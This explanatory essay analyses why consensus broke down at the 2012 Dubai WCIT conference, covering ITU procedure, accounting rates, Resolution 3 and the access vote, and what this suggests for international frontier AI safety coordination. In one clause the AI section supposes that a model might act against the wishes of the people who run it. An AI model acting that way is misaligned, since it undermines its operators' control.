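# What the collapse of consensus at the 2012 Dubai telecommunications conference predicts for frontier AI safety coordination

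## What was the 2012 Dubai conference deciding, and what does it have to do with AI safety?

At the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12), held in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012, governments tried to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a 1988 treaty on cross-border telecommunications services. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, organised the conference. Delegates wanted full consensus, but only 89 states signed the new text and 55 did not. Much of the dispute concerned the internet, a word that does not appear in the ten articles of the 1988 treaty.

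The conference is relevant to AI because governments are again arguing about who should make international rules for a technology that private companies, most of them in a few countries, build and run. How similar the two cases are depends partly on how the ITU works.

### The ITU and how it decides

Twenty European states founded the organisation in 1865, as the International Telegraph Union, to connect their telegraph networks. It had 193 member states at the time of the Dubai conference and has 194 now. Around 900 companies, universities and other bodies are also members. Each member state has one vote under the ITU's constitution. Company members may help to adopt non-binding technical recommendations, but they have no vote on a treaty. The ITU's *General Rules* normally allow them to attend most committees as observers at a conference like the one in Dubai.

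In a brief for the conference, the ITU (2012) stressed that every member state has the same voice, "regardless of size or wealth", so Tonga's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

The ITRs and the Radio Regulations are the two sets of regulations under the ITU's constitution that bind its members. The Radio Regulations allocate radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years and sets general policy. A conference such as Dubai's has a narrower role. It may revise the ITRs in part, or completely in exceptional cases, but it may not contradict the constitution.

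According to ITU's *What's the difference between types of texts*, a guide to conference procedure, delegations reach almost all decisions by consensus. If consensus fails, they can vote, and a proposal passes if more delegations vote for it than against it. Abstentions do not count. Seventeen of the 193 members had no vote at the time, because they had fallen behind with their dues or had not joined the current constitution. If 140 delegations with voting rights were present and 40 abstained, 51 votes would be enough to add a sentence to a treaty.

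Those 51 votes would not bind anyone to the sentence, because a government takes on the treaty's obligations only by ratifying it. A government can also enter a reservation, a formal statement that it will not apply a particular provision. Most telecommunications rules work only if the parties at both ends of a connection accept them, so a rule that half the countries reject is much less useful to the half that voted for it. The custom of deciding by consensus therefore has a practical purpose as well as being courteous.

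### What the 1988 treaty regulated

A conference in Melbourne adopted the ITRs in December 1988, replacing separate regulations for the telegraph and the telephone. They took effect in July 1990, and by 2010, 178 states had ratified them, according to ITU's *The International Telecommunication Regulations*. But the negotiations had been difficult. *WATTC-88* (Drake, 1988) describes how the preparatory committee approved a draft in 1987 without consensus, over objections from the United States, the United Kingdom and corporate observers. The ITU's secretary-general, Richard Butler, then offered a compromise draft to break the deadlock.

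States adopted a loose treaty, published as ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations* (1989). Its preamble recognises each country's "sovereign right" to regulate its telecommunications, and many articles leave carriers to settle matters by mutual agreement. In their review of the Dubai conference, Pepper and Sharp, two employees of the network-equipment company Cisco, point out that most of those carriers were government-owned monopolies.

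Article 6 deals with money. When someone in country A telephoned country B, the caller paid only A's carrier, although B's carrier carried part of the call. The two carriers therefore agreed on an "accounting rate" per minute and usually split it in half, as ITU's *What is the Accounting Rate System* explains. Whichever carrier sent more minutes than it received paid the other half the rate for each extra minute, so if traffic was equal, neither owed anything, whatever the rate. Suppose the rate was $1, A sent B 10 million minutes, and B sent 4 million back. A's carrier then owed B's carrier $0.50 for each of the 6 million extra minutes, or $3 million.

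Traffic was seldom equal. People in rich countries called poor countries more than the reverse, and the agreed rates were often well above cost. Some carriers deliberately widened the traffic imbalance by pricing outgoing calls so high that their customers asked friends abroad to call them instead. Carriers in rich countries did this too. Huston, of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, notes that in the early 1990s a call from France to the United States cost five to ten times as much as the same call in the other direction.

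The ITU estimated that gross settlement payments came to $28.4 billion in 1995, more than half of all international telephone revenue. At least $40 billion flowed to developing countries this way between 1993 and 1998, and the ITU found no other net flow of telecommunications assistance close to that size. According to Ó Siochrú's *The ITU, the WTO and Accounting Rates* (1997), the American deficit had passed $5 billion by 1996, and the United States was threatening deep cuts.

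Critics saw the payments as a subsidy to inefficient monopolies. Defenders answered that the large carriers pressing for lower rates wanted higher margins, since they had rarely passed earlier cuts on to their customers. Both complaints can be true, and either way, a finance ministry that relied on the payments had good reason to want a treaty that protected them.

Article 9 offered a way round the payment system. It lets governments allow operators to make "special arrangements" with one another for specialised networks, on their own financial and technical terms. Pepper and Sharp credit these arrangements with the physical connections on which the international internet grew. Anthony Rutkowski, an ITU official who worked on the treaty, goes further in CircleID's *Marking the 30th Anniversary of the Internet and Cybersecurity Treaty* (2020), claiming that nobody could lawfully use leased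 international lines to offer internet services to the public before the treaty took effect. This is a strong claim from a partisan memoir, but the weaker claim that the 1988 treaty left room for the internet to grow has wider support, including from Selim, chair of the ITU's expert group on the treaty, in *The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs)*.

### Why states reopened it

By the late 1990s the payment system was breaking down. Governments were selling their carriers and allowing competition. In 1997 the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, opted out of the accounting-rate system, and many countries followed. The internet weakened the system further, because a carrier could now send a call over the internet into the destination country, hand it to the telephone network there as if it were a local call, and pay the much lower domestic rate. Huston observes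 that settlement income shrank for many developing countries, and that the internet traffic that replaced the calls was itself a net cost to them.

Hill (2014), in *The New International Telecommunication Regulations and the Internet*, dates the first calls for revision to 1998. Hill led the secretariat's team on substantive issues in Dubai and defends the resulting treaty. States then disagreed for years about whether to revise anything. Some thought the old text worked and wanted no new subjects in it, some wanted to cut the obsolete parts, and others wanted new rules on fraud or cybersecurity. In 2006 the Plenipotentiary Conference ordered a review, which led to the Dubai conference.

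Part of the trouble was the definition of telecommunication in the ITU's constitution, which covers any transmission of "signs, signals, writing, images and sounds" by wire, radio or other electromagnetic means. Selim notes that many governments take this to include at least parts of the internet, while others do not.

Several states wanted governments to act against "number misuse", a type of telephone fraud in which someone diverts a call away from the country whose number the caller dialled, so that the carrier there loses its share of the payment. Some wanted to apply the same rule to internet addresses, which could have made ordinary network engineering an offence. As Huston explains, internet operators routinely intercept traffic. For example, a cache answers a request for a web page with a stored copy, and a firewall discards packets that break its rules.

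### Two ideas of who should make the rules

Such proposals reflected a disagreement about who should make the international rules for digital technology. Supporters of the sovereignty model wanted governments to make them, each with an equal voice and preferably in UN bodies. Supporters of the multistakeholder model wanted companies, engineers, civil society and governments to make the rules together, with no government majority able to impose them. In 2012, internet governance largely followed the multistakeholder model. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinated domain names under a contract with the US government, and engineers wrote the technical standards in their own open bodies.

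Both models entered UN language at the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed that the management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic". They put off deciding how to organise it, and a working group was asked to prepare proposals, according to an account from the publisher Tudor Rose.

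Two years later, the World Summit on the Information Society adopted the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), which included a paragraph supporting each side's position. In paragraph 35, authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States", and companies have a role in "the technical and economic fields". In paragraph 55, governments accept that existing arrangements have worked, "with the private sector taking the lead in day-to-day operations".

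The summit also called for "enhanced cooperation", so that governments could act on an equal footing in public policy while staying out of daily technical work. And it created the Internet Governance Forum, a place for discussion that was open to all sides and had no power to bind or oversee anyone.

None of this settled where engineering stops and policy starts. The governments excluded technical matters "that do not impact on international public policy issues" from their own remit, which is circular. A government could cite the Tunis Agenda to argue either that allocating internet addresses is a technical matter or that it isn't.

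Each model also served the interests of its supporters. One vote per state gives developing countries more influence than they have in a market or a meeting of engineers, and some of them had settlement income to defend. Other governments wanted more control over their networks at home. In the foreword to Hill's book, the Zurich law professor Rolf Weber writes that the advocates of "cyber-sovereignty" appealed mainly to national security. The multistakeholder model suited the United States and its allies, whose companies and engineers were prominent in the bodies that already ran the internet. Many civil-society groups backed it because they feared that governments would use a treaty to justify censorship. The Internet Society (2012), a non-profit association that promotes an open internet, warned before Dubai that a careless outcome "could undermine the innovative potential of networks worldwide".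 Because principle and interest supported the same position in each camp, a delegate's speech is poor evidence of which one motivated that position.

### Frontier AI and the three tasks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, develop these models. Such a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, or it might act against the wishes of the people who run it. The harm in each case could cross borders. Governments that want to reduce these risks together have at least three practical tasks.

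Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States jointly tested a model from the company Anthropic before its release, including its abilities in biology and hacking. Cooperating on evaluations means that one country trusts another's tests, or gives outsiders access to a model that it regards as a commercial or military asset.

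Incident reporting means that a developer or a government tells an authority or other parties when an AI system has caused serious harm or nearly done so. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The ITRs contain a similar but more limited duty. Under Article 7 of the 1988 text, a state that suspends international services must immediately notify the ITU's secretary-general, who informs all other members.

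Compute controls are rules on who may buy, own or remotely use the advanced chips that train and run frontier AI. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. This task differs in kind from the other two because a measure one state takes for safety leaves another state worse off.

The failure in Dubai is stronger evidence about AI rules if the same governments take the same sides for similar reasons, and if they negotiate in a forum where a majority can adopt a text that the minority is free to refuse. It also matters what a state loses by refusing. A state that rejected the Dubai text still had the 1988 treaty and its special arrangements, and its telephones kept working. Frontier AI has no older global treaty to fall back on. A government that stays out of an incident-reporting scheme may miss a warning it needed, whereas one targeted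 by chip controls has little to lose by rejecting them.

The number of signatories also matters less for a frontier AI treaty than it does in the ITU, where 89 signatures out of 144 are a clear majority. Two countries' signatures could cover most of the technology, and a treaty with 190 parties that lacked those two would cover very little of it.

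## How did consensus break down in Dubai?

Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 member states came to Dubai with 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*. They had twelve days to agree on one treaty. In his opening speech, ITU secretary-general Touré assured them that the conference was not about internet governance and urged them to reach consensus "in the true tradition of ITU", as the live captions in ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 1* (2012) show. Many delegates took this as a promise to avoid votes, and the Dutch later said they had heard it several times. Touré could not guarantee it, because the rules allowed votes.

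Canada wanted delegates to agree first on the treaty's scope, and above all that it would exclude the internet. They never settled the question of scope, so they argued about it again under almost every clause.

Governments had not yet settled into fixed camps early in the conference. On the second day, Tunisia asked for a reference to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The United States, the European Union, Canada and China were all in the broad majority that rejected the request, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *World Conference on International Telecom Kicks Off In Political Style* (2012). Nine days later, these same governments split over human rights.

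### Russia's internet chapter

On the opening afternoon, Russia asked the plenary, the full meeting of all delegations, to take up its proposal for a new article on the internet. The proposal described the internet as both global infrastructure and part of each state's national infrastructure. The word "national" mattered because the treaty already recognised every state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications, so a government that accepted Russia's description could claim the same right over the internet.

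Russia then joined China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria and Sudan in a longer draft, which leaked around the conference's middle weekend. It would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, and let each government regulate the part inside its borders. The draft also listed Egypt as a sponsor, but Egypt denied sponsoring it. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 10 December.

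The conference's chair, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the Emirati telecommunications regulator, had meanwhile moved the hardest issues to a small group of regional representatives. He introduced a consolidated draft treaty late on 11 December. Ermert (2012) reported in *WCIT* that the internet was still "not completely out" of the text.

One remnant was a provision on how states manage names, numbers and addresses. Al-Ghanim considered it a statement of fact, but Canada objected and he eventually dropped it. On the last evening the African states tried to add "naming, addressing and identification" to a neighbouring provision about telephone numbers. Canada objected again, and the African states withdrew the request, to applause. The adopted provision covers telephone numbers only, so on this point the opponents of an internet treaty got what they wanted.

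### Operators, security and spam

The 1988 treaty applied to government telephone administrations and to private carriers that a government had formally recognised. Arab states wanted the new treaty to cover "operating agencies" without qualification. The ITU's constitution defines an operating agency as anyone who runs an installation intended for international telecommunications or capable of interfering with it. That could include a company that runs a private network, and perhaps one that hosts websites.

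Panama found wording that most delegations could accept. The treaty's provisions would apply to agencies "authorized or recognized by a Member State" to offer international services to the public. This leaves out most private networks. But "authorized" is broader than "recognized", and in a country that licenses internet providers it could include those providers. The British complained that the wording still did not match the ITU's constitution.

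By 12 December the security article had shrunk to a single sentence: states "shall individually and collectively endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks, to avoid technical harm and support the "harmonious development" of international services. Russia told the plenary that its group of former Soviet states had arrived with eight proposals on security and had settled for this short paragraph.

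The United States and the Europeans objected to the word "security", which some governments also use when they suppress political speech. In the debate transcribed in ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 10* (2012), Poland wanted to put "technical" in front of the word, and Australia suggested a reference to network infrastructure. Germany wanted to strike "harmonious", fearing that someone would connect it with content. Touré confirmed that the article was about technical infrastructure and offered to drop "harmonious". The Emirati delegate refused any change. He called the text "a compromise of a compromise" and threatened to bring back everything the Arab states had withdrawn.

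The two sides disagreed partly about what they had already agreed. Al-Ghanim said European negotiators had accepted this exact wording in the small group. Germany pointed to the square brackets around the article, which mark unsettled wording in a draft treaty. Regional representatives had saved time by bargaining privately, but the governments outside the room did not feel bound by the result. The adopted article kept both "security" and "harmonious".

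Under the next article, states "should endeavour to take necessary measures" against unsolicited bulk electronic communications (spam). Its supporters included Arab and African states. Critics objected that somebody has to examine messages to identify spam, so a government could use the article to justify filtering mail it dislikes. Networks can often recognise spam by its volume and source without reading it, but the article does not limit governments to those methods.

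Al-Ghanim offered to exclude content from the treaty's scope to make both articles acceptable, but his wording confused people. On the last evening, nobody objected when Iran, speaking for the Asia-Pacific states, proposed a clearer sentence: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications."

A government that cited the new treaty to defend censorship would therefore have to explain that sentence away. It would also have little need for the treaty, because the ITU's constitution already allows states to stop private communications that appear dangerous to their security or contrary to their laws. The fear that these two articles would create a new power to censor was exaggerated. A more reasonable worry was that they would bring security and spam, which other bodies already handled, into an organisation where only governments vote.

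### The "sense of the room"

Resolution 3, on the internet, was a substitute for the provisions that Russia and its partners had given up. A resolution does not bind states as a treaty article does, and Britain, for one, was prepared to accept a suitable resolution as part of a wider deal.

ITU's *To foster an enabling environment for the greater growth of the Internet* (2012) includes language that supports each side. It acknowledges the contribution of all stakeholder groups, but adds that all governments should have an equal role in, and responsibility for, international internet governance. It invites states to discuss internet matters within the ITU's mandate at ITU meetings. It also instructs the secretary-general to help the ITU play an active part in the multistakeholder model "as expressed in" paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda. Paragraph 35 reserves public policy to states, and the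 instruction does not cite paragraph 55, which favours the private sector. An American or Swedish delegate could fairly suspect that the resolution was endorsing the sovereignty model while calling it multistakeholder.

The plenary reached the resolution late on 12 December. Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States had not come to Dubai expecting to discuss the internet, and European delegations also spoke against the text. At about 1:30 a.m., Al-Ghanim asked for a "sense of the room", and delegates held up their name plates. He then declared the resolution adopted by the majority, according to Ermert's (2012) report from the hall, *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain entered reservations.

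When the next session opened at 9.30, New Zealand's delegate asked whether there had been a vote and, if so, wanted the record to show that New Zealand had voted against. The resolution stood, even though Al-Ghanim replied that what had happened "was not a vote". He said he had only sounded "the temperature of the room" and that a large majority had been in favour (ITU, *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 12*, 2012).

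The decision on the resolution did not follow the conference's own procedure for either a vote or consensus. Nobody counted votes, and Italy's delegate said that afternoon that most of the room had stayed silent. There was no consensus either, because several governments had openly opposed the resolution.

In Next TV's *ITU Internet Resolution Draws Fire*, ITU spokesman Paul Conneally kept to the chair's version and denied that anyone had voted. Reporters Without Borders protested in an alert published by IFEX (2012) that the chair had declared a text adopted without putting it to a vote. The American advocacy group Public Knowledge was milder. Its *Sorting out the past 36 hours at the WCIT* welcomed the chair's clarification and accepted that long negotiations produce genuine confusion, but warned that "dubious procedures" would help nobody.

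The episode changed how the Europeans negotiated. The Dutch delegate said the conference had moved away from an acceptable outcome overnight, and that approving further clauses one at a time might not bring it back. Portugal, speaking for Europe, asked to see everything that remained as one package, with time to consult governments. Al-Ghanim, exasperated, said he had spent two days building a compromise and a group of its participants was now abandoning it "one after one". From then on, the European governments judged the treaty as a whole, so a clause they disliked could lead them to refuse to sign even if they could have accepted it on its own.

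### Who should pay for internet traffic

Delegates could still agree about other things. On the same day they settled a dispute over money that had alarmed internet companies for months.

Earlier in 2012 the European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association, which represents Europe's large carriers, had proposed that networks negotiate payments for internet traffic on the principle that the sender pays, as in telephone settlements. A video service sends a carrier far more data than it receives, so the video service's side would have paid the carrier. A trade association cannot propose treaty text, and European governments declined to do so for the operators. But Arab and African states wanted provisions with a similar aim in the article on charging.

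The Emirati delegate thought carriers deserved reasonable compensation because their role had changed. Previously, they had dealt only with the customers to whom they provided calls and text messages. Now they also had to carry the growing traffic between those customers and the companies that provided applications.

Bob Horton, an Australian who chaired the drafting group on this article, recommended deleting almost all of these additional provisions. He said some repeated text already agreed, while others fell outside the treaty or told national regulators how to do their jobs, which he compared to teaching them "how to suck eggs". Brazil at first insisted on keeping one provision, then gave it up to save time.

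The conference moved the subject into a resolution instead. Horton's draft invited states to promote commercial agreements based on several principles, including "reasonable compensation" for carrying traffic. Cyprus, Sweden, Japan and Britain wanted to delete the invitation, while Burkina Faso insisted on keeping it. The invitation stayed in, addressed only to "concerned" states, but the ITU's summary of the adopted version mentions fair competition and innovation, not compensation. The resolution leaves the details to an ITU study group, which can only make recommendations.

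African delegates had already had a similar disappointment over invoicing. Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso were the only African countries at a drafting session that ran until midnight on 11 December. They left believing that their provisions would go into the treaty, but learned in the plenary the next evening that Horton's group meant to send the provisions to the study group instead. The United States and Europe got most of what they wanted on payments. This helps explain why the African states were unwilling to withdraw another request the following night.

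### The vote on access

Poland opened a debate about human rights at the start of the conference. The debate led to a preamble sentence in which states "affirm their commitment" to apply the treaty in a way that "respects and upholds their human rights obligations". The Netherlands said this sentence would make the whole package much easier to accept. Malaysia did not think it belonged in the treaty. The United States wanted to add that the treaty did not change those obligations in any way.

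On the afternoon of 13 December, Algeria's delegate argued that each UN agency had its own human right to look after, and that the ITU's was access to networks. The plenary left the sentence in brackets at his request, according to ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 13* (2012).

At half past seven that evening Al-Ghanim presented the entire treaty as a package, saying that delegates had already agreed on more than 95 per cent of it. Argentina listed 16 Latin American and Caribbean states that supported it, and Turkey was ready to sign the next day. But Al-Ghanim had left out a draft provision on non-discriminatory access to networks because the group working on it still disagreed about the wording. Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, asked to add the idea to the preamble, directly after the words on human rights.

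The demand had a history. In November, an ITU standards assembly had recommended that members refrain from unilateral or discriminatory actions that could cut another member off from public internet sites, according to an ITU press release from the following month. In Dubai, Cuba proposed four additions to the treaty's article on the international network (ITU, 2012). One of its proposals used language close to the African clause. According to a brief by the digital-rights group Access Now, Cuba aimed this text at the American sanctions against it, which the text would have made illegal under international law. Cuba's attempt failed, but Access Now thought that moving the idea into the preamble could serve the same political purpose.

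Sanctions plausibly explain some of the support, but not all of it. Sudan, which was also under American sanctions, told the plenary about its difficulties with internet access and cited the November resolution. Iran, another target, asked for the vote. But most of the African states were not under such sanctions, and Botswana's delegate argued that a government cannot offer its citizens online schooling or health care unless the country itself has access to international services.

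Sweden, Britain and Switzerland objected that human rights belong to individuals, and that a telecommunications conference should not invent one for states. China answered that states have rights too, such as a right to development, and asked why developing countries should give up the sentence they wanted when other countries had got theirs. Togo's delegate proposed, to applause, that if the treaty would not recognise a state's right of access, the conference should have the courage to deny that right in writing.

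Al-Ghanim, the chair, tried to separate access from human rights by giving access its own paragraph: "These Regulations recognize the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services." This addressed Botswana's point that the clause was not about human rights. Canada still objected. Touré had already advised Al-Ghanim to keep the original text and leave human rights to the UN Human Rights Council, and Al-Ghanim now ruled that the preamble would stay as it was.

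Iran then raised a point of order and moved to close the debate and put the African proposal to a show of hands. The delegates voted first on closing the debate, with 93 in favour, none against and 16 abstaining. They then voted on the new paragraph, with 77 in favour, 33 against and 8 abstaining.

These figures come from the captions in ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 14* (2012), which carry a warning that they are a rough draft. The ITU restricts official minutes, such as its *Minutes of the fifteenth Plenary Meeting* (2013), to registered users. But the arithmetic supports the captions. The counts of 77 and 33 add up to 110, and Al-Ghanim announced a required majority of 56, which is correct for 110 votes cast.

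The chair declared the one-sentence paragraph adopted, then immediately declared the entire treaty adopted too, although the delegates had voted only on that paragraph.

The sentence is legally weak. It is in the preamble, does not say who must provide the access, and has no means of enforcement. A country under sanctions could quote it in a speech or a complaint, but would struggle to win a case with it. The way the sentence passed did more harm than its wording, because a majority overruled the minority on a treaty text after ten days of assurances that the conference would work by consensus.

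### Refusals and signatures

Kramer spoke first after the vote and said that the United States could not sign the treaty in its current form, citing the text on spam and the provisions on internet governance. Britain said that it had come for a revised treaty "but not at any cost". Canada, Denmark and the Czech Republic also refused. Australia did too, according to *WCIT Watch Day 11*, a dispatch from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Poland rejected the current text but said it would consult the public. The Netherlands said it would take the text home to its ministers and parliament, and Sweden, New Zealand, Kenya and Costa Rica asked for time.

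*WCIT*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi, called the access clause "the nail in the coffin", and Ermert also thought the vote had ended many states' chance of agreeing. But the speeches that evening point to older grievances. Of the eleven delegations that refused or asked for time, only Britain's specifically named the access clause, which had just passed. The most common complaints were about security, spam and Resolution 3. The United States and the Europeans had already announced their limits on the treaty's scope the day before. At least 22 of the 55 states that did not sign had not voted against the access clause.

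The vote may still have led some countries not to sign. Chile and Peru were on Argentina's list of supporters before the vote, but neither signed the next day. The amendment could explain that, but so could the refusal of the United States and most of Europe to sign.

Touré answered critics that the treaty contained no provisions on the internet and that the attached Resolution 3 was not binding. The articles indeed do not mention the internet. EDRi conceded that the resolution was non-binding, but argued that it gave states too large a role and stretched the ITU's technical mandate into public policy. That argument does not depend on any single clause, because governments that raise a subject at every ITU meeting can gradually make it part of the ITU's work. Resolution 3 invited them to raise the internet in this way.

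The objection frustrated signatories. South Africa's delegate, speaking for the African states, described a "surreal situation" in which delegates could not even say the words "internet" or "spam". The delegate said other speakers kept referring them to international forums that, in the group's experience, did not include developing countries, whose citizens were merely consumers of the internet. South Africa also considered the result a good agreement that everyone could still gain from. Egypt and Qatar, which supported the outcome, spoke in favour of a multistakeholder internet, so not every supporter of the treaty wanted governments to take over the internet.

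On 14 December, 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed the new treaty. The 55 that did not included the United States, Japan and the whole European Union, but also Kenya, Colombia and Costa Rica. India did not sign, although its delegate had congratulated the chair on the conference's success the evening before. At the closing ceremony, Touré pointed out that the signatories were a clear majority and represented most of the world's unconnected people, and said he hoped others would join after consulting their capitals. The 1988 treaty remained in force for countries that had not joined.

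## Why did states split, and when do divided states still agree on common rules?

Most of the governments that signed in Dubai were in Africa, Asia and Latin America. By the ITU's regional groups, 38 of the 89 signatories were in Africa, 26 in Asia and the Middle East, 18 in the Americas, 6 in eastern Europe and northern Asia, and one, Turkey, in western Europe.

The signing countries had about 3.8 billion people and the non-signatories 2.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *Who Signed The ITU WCIT Treaty... And Who Didn't* (2012). Nearly half of the people in non-signatory countries lived in India. But Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, estimated in the Internet Governance Project's *ITU Phobia* (2012) that the non-signatories had about two thirds of the world's telecommunications and internet economy.

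### Democracies on both sides

Nearly all the autocracies signed the treaty, but the democracies were divided, so some observers were half right to see a split between autocracies and democracies. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Argentina, Botswana and Ghana signed, while India, Kenya, Colombia, Costa Rica, Chile, Peru, Mongolia and the Philippines did not. STL Partners, a telecommunications consultancy, was puzzled that Belarus, "a very authoritarian state", did not sign.

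Wealth and alliances also don't fully explain which states signed. Qatar, Kuwait and Singapore were among the richest countries in the world and signed, while Moldova and Kenya were poor and did not. South Korea signed although the United States, its main ally, refused. Armenia and Belarus did not sign, although Russia, their military ally, did.

A signature is also an imprecise measure of what a government wanted. So many delegations were hedging on the last evening that LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) and Al-Bab's *Internet survives as Dubai conference collapses* both listed Egypt and Qatar as refusing to sign, though both countries signed the next day. Kenya's formal declaration in ITU's *Declarations and Reservations* (2012) is worded as if Kenya were signing, yet Kenya is not on the list of signatories. Al-Ghanim, the conference chair, said some of the 55 non-signers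 needed to hold consultations first (Khalil, AFP, 2012). Thailand signed but declared that its signature did not oblige it to accept the new rules later.

In *Visualizing Swing States in the Global Internet Governance Debate* (2014), Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus of the American think tank New America looked for the "swing states" in this middle ground, meaning countries with mixed loyalties and enough resources to influence an international process. They first set aside two solid blocs: authoritarian states that had signed, and refusers that belonged to the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) or the Freedom Online Coalition, whose members promise to support a free internet. They also dropped the least developed countries and those with fewer than two million people, which left 54 countries.

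From these they chose 30. Thirteen had refused to sign, including India, Kenya, Colombia, Costa Rica and Belarus. Five had signed despite belonging to the OECD (Mexico, South Korea and Turkey) or to the Freedom Online Coalition (Ghana and Tunisia). The other twelve, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, had signed and ranked high on indicators such as internet access, civil society and the presence of a technology industry. This selection leaves out the poorest countries, which makes sense for a study of influence in general, but each of those countries has the same vote in the ITU as Brazil.

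### How far principles explain the signatures

If the dispute was about principle, a government's general view of the state's role in the world should predict whether it signed. Hulvey (2022) tested this in *Cyber Sovereignty* with a measure of how far each country's votes at the United Nations usually are from those of the United States. Of the 49 countries closest to the United States, 7 signed, compared with 35 of the 44 in the middle group and 47 of the 49 furthest away.

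Hulvey also ran a regression, which estimates how one characteristic changes the probability of signing while the others stay fixed. Distance from the United States and membership of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, made signing more likely, while wider internet access made it less likely. Neither exports to China nor defence agreements with the United States made a clear difference. But with only about 140 countries, the regression could easily miss a modest effect, and some of its estimates are very imprecise. For Denmark, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of signing runs from 0 to 63 per cent.

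Hulvey concludes that China won the argument by presenting the treaty as a matter of sovereignty, an idea with wide appeal among former colonies, but the data do not establish this. A country's UN votes reflect its alliances, income and history as well as its principles, and many delegations had settled their positions before China spoke. The voting measure also puts Russia among the seven "liberal" signatories, although Russia had proposed the internet chapter. The regression links signing to projects in China's Digital Silk Road, but China launched that programme after the conference, and friendly relations could have produced both the signature and the projects.

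Hulvey's case study has a similar problem. It presents the African access clause as a modified version of a proposal China made on 12 December. But the ITU's November assembly and Cuba had both put forward similar ideas, so China was supporting an idea others had brought to Dubai.

Principle best explains the positions of Russia and the United States, the leaders of the two camps, since both had held them for years. It explains the choices of many African signatories less well. A contributor to IPWatchdog, an American intellectual-property site, thought they had come for help with access, infrastructure and problems such as phishing, and wanted to stay close to an organisation that might provide it. Some did care about having an equal voice, as South Africa's speech on the last evening showed, but that does not mean they wanted censorship.

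### Money and the power to refuse

Lost settlement income helps explain why developing countries wanted a new treaty, but much less about why they signed this one, which gave them little of what they had asked for on payments. Ghana signed with a declaration dissociating itself from anything that resulted in the deregulation of telecommunications, so at least one signatory still had the old system of regulated carriers in mind.

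The package did contain smaller benefits. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* lists more transparent prices for mobile roaming, a resolution on a common emergency number, and help connecting landlocked countries and small islands to international fibre-optic cables. STL Partners suggested that such provisions mattered more to many governments than the internet did. The list of signatories gives this some support, since 20 of the 89 are landlocked. But Armenia, Belarus, Moldova, Mongolia and Serbia are also landlocked and did not sign.

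Hulvey found that countries with higher incomes per head were more likely to sign when internet access and the other characteristics were held fixed, so it isn't clear that countries signed because they were poor. The Gulf oil states may account for some of this link between income and signing.

Market power is better at explaining which states could refuse to sign without serious consequences. American and European networks exchanged traffic under private contracts that did not depend on the new treaty, so they could carry on as before if their governments stayed out. A small country that hoped for ITU assistance had more reason to stay on good terms with the organisation, and signing was an easy way to do so.

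### Would better procedure have saved the treaty?

Pepper and Sharp think disagreement over the access clause did more than any other to widen the split, because delegations had no time to consult their capitals about it. Delegations had reason to consult because, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted, the clause appeared to create a right new to telecommunications law.

Other accounts put more weight on the previous night's show of name plates on Resolution 3, which invited states to discuss the internet at ITU meetings. STL Partners thought it had "almost certainly hardened opinions" among delegates who already suspected a hidden agenda. In his first report for the Internet Governance Project, Mueller suggested the access vote as a possible cause of the collapse, but in his longer analysis he emphasised the resolution. He also wrote there that Touré had kept his promise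 of consensus on the treaty itself, which is wrong because the access clause passed by a vote.

Some countries that had asked for time or had backed the package before the vote would probably have signed the treaty if the procedure had been handled better. The United States is much less likely to have signed, because it objected to the text itself.

A more careful chair could not simply have waited for agreement on Resolution 3, either. Mueller thought it could never have gained consensus, so Al-Ghanim would have had to drop it. But Russia had been given the resolution as compensation for losing its internet chapter, so dropping it to please the Europeans could have lost Russia's support.

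Pepper and Sharp expected some of the 55 states that had not signed the treaty to join over the next few years. Whether they did is a fair test of the procedural explanation, because a government that objected only to a rushed vote could study the text at home and join later.

### Was the fear of the ITU exaggerated?

Mueller explained the split less charitably, as "ITU-phobia", a belief that the organisation could take over the internet if a treaty even mentioned spam or security. In his view the ITU was weak and getting weaker. It could not enforce its own rules, its traditional telephone business was in decline, and governments had used the World Trade Organization instead to open up telecommunications markets in the 1990s. It did not control the internet's names, routing or main technical standards.

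Mueller rebutted one argument from a member of the British delegation, who wanted people to read the security article together with an ITU standard on deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic. The delegate accepted that the standard was far from mandatory but thought the article brought it closer to becoming so. Mueller pointed out that the article does not mention the standard and that the ITU has no power to order a British network to install anything.

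Mueller criticized American strategy nearly as harshly. He argued that if the United States thought the treaty so dangerous, it could have joined the Europeans four or five years earlier and stopped the revision. Instead, it declared in March 2008 that a revision was necessary. At Dubai it kept out almost everything it opposed, yet it treated the result as a defeat.

He did not side with the treaty's promoters either. He told readers to discount the ITU's "happy talk" and criticised Touré's handling of Resolution 3. He thought governing the internet by one vote per state would be a disaster for free communication. He complained that Washington had confused the ITU with the governments that used it.

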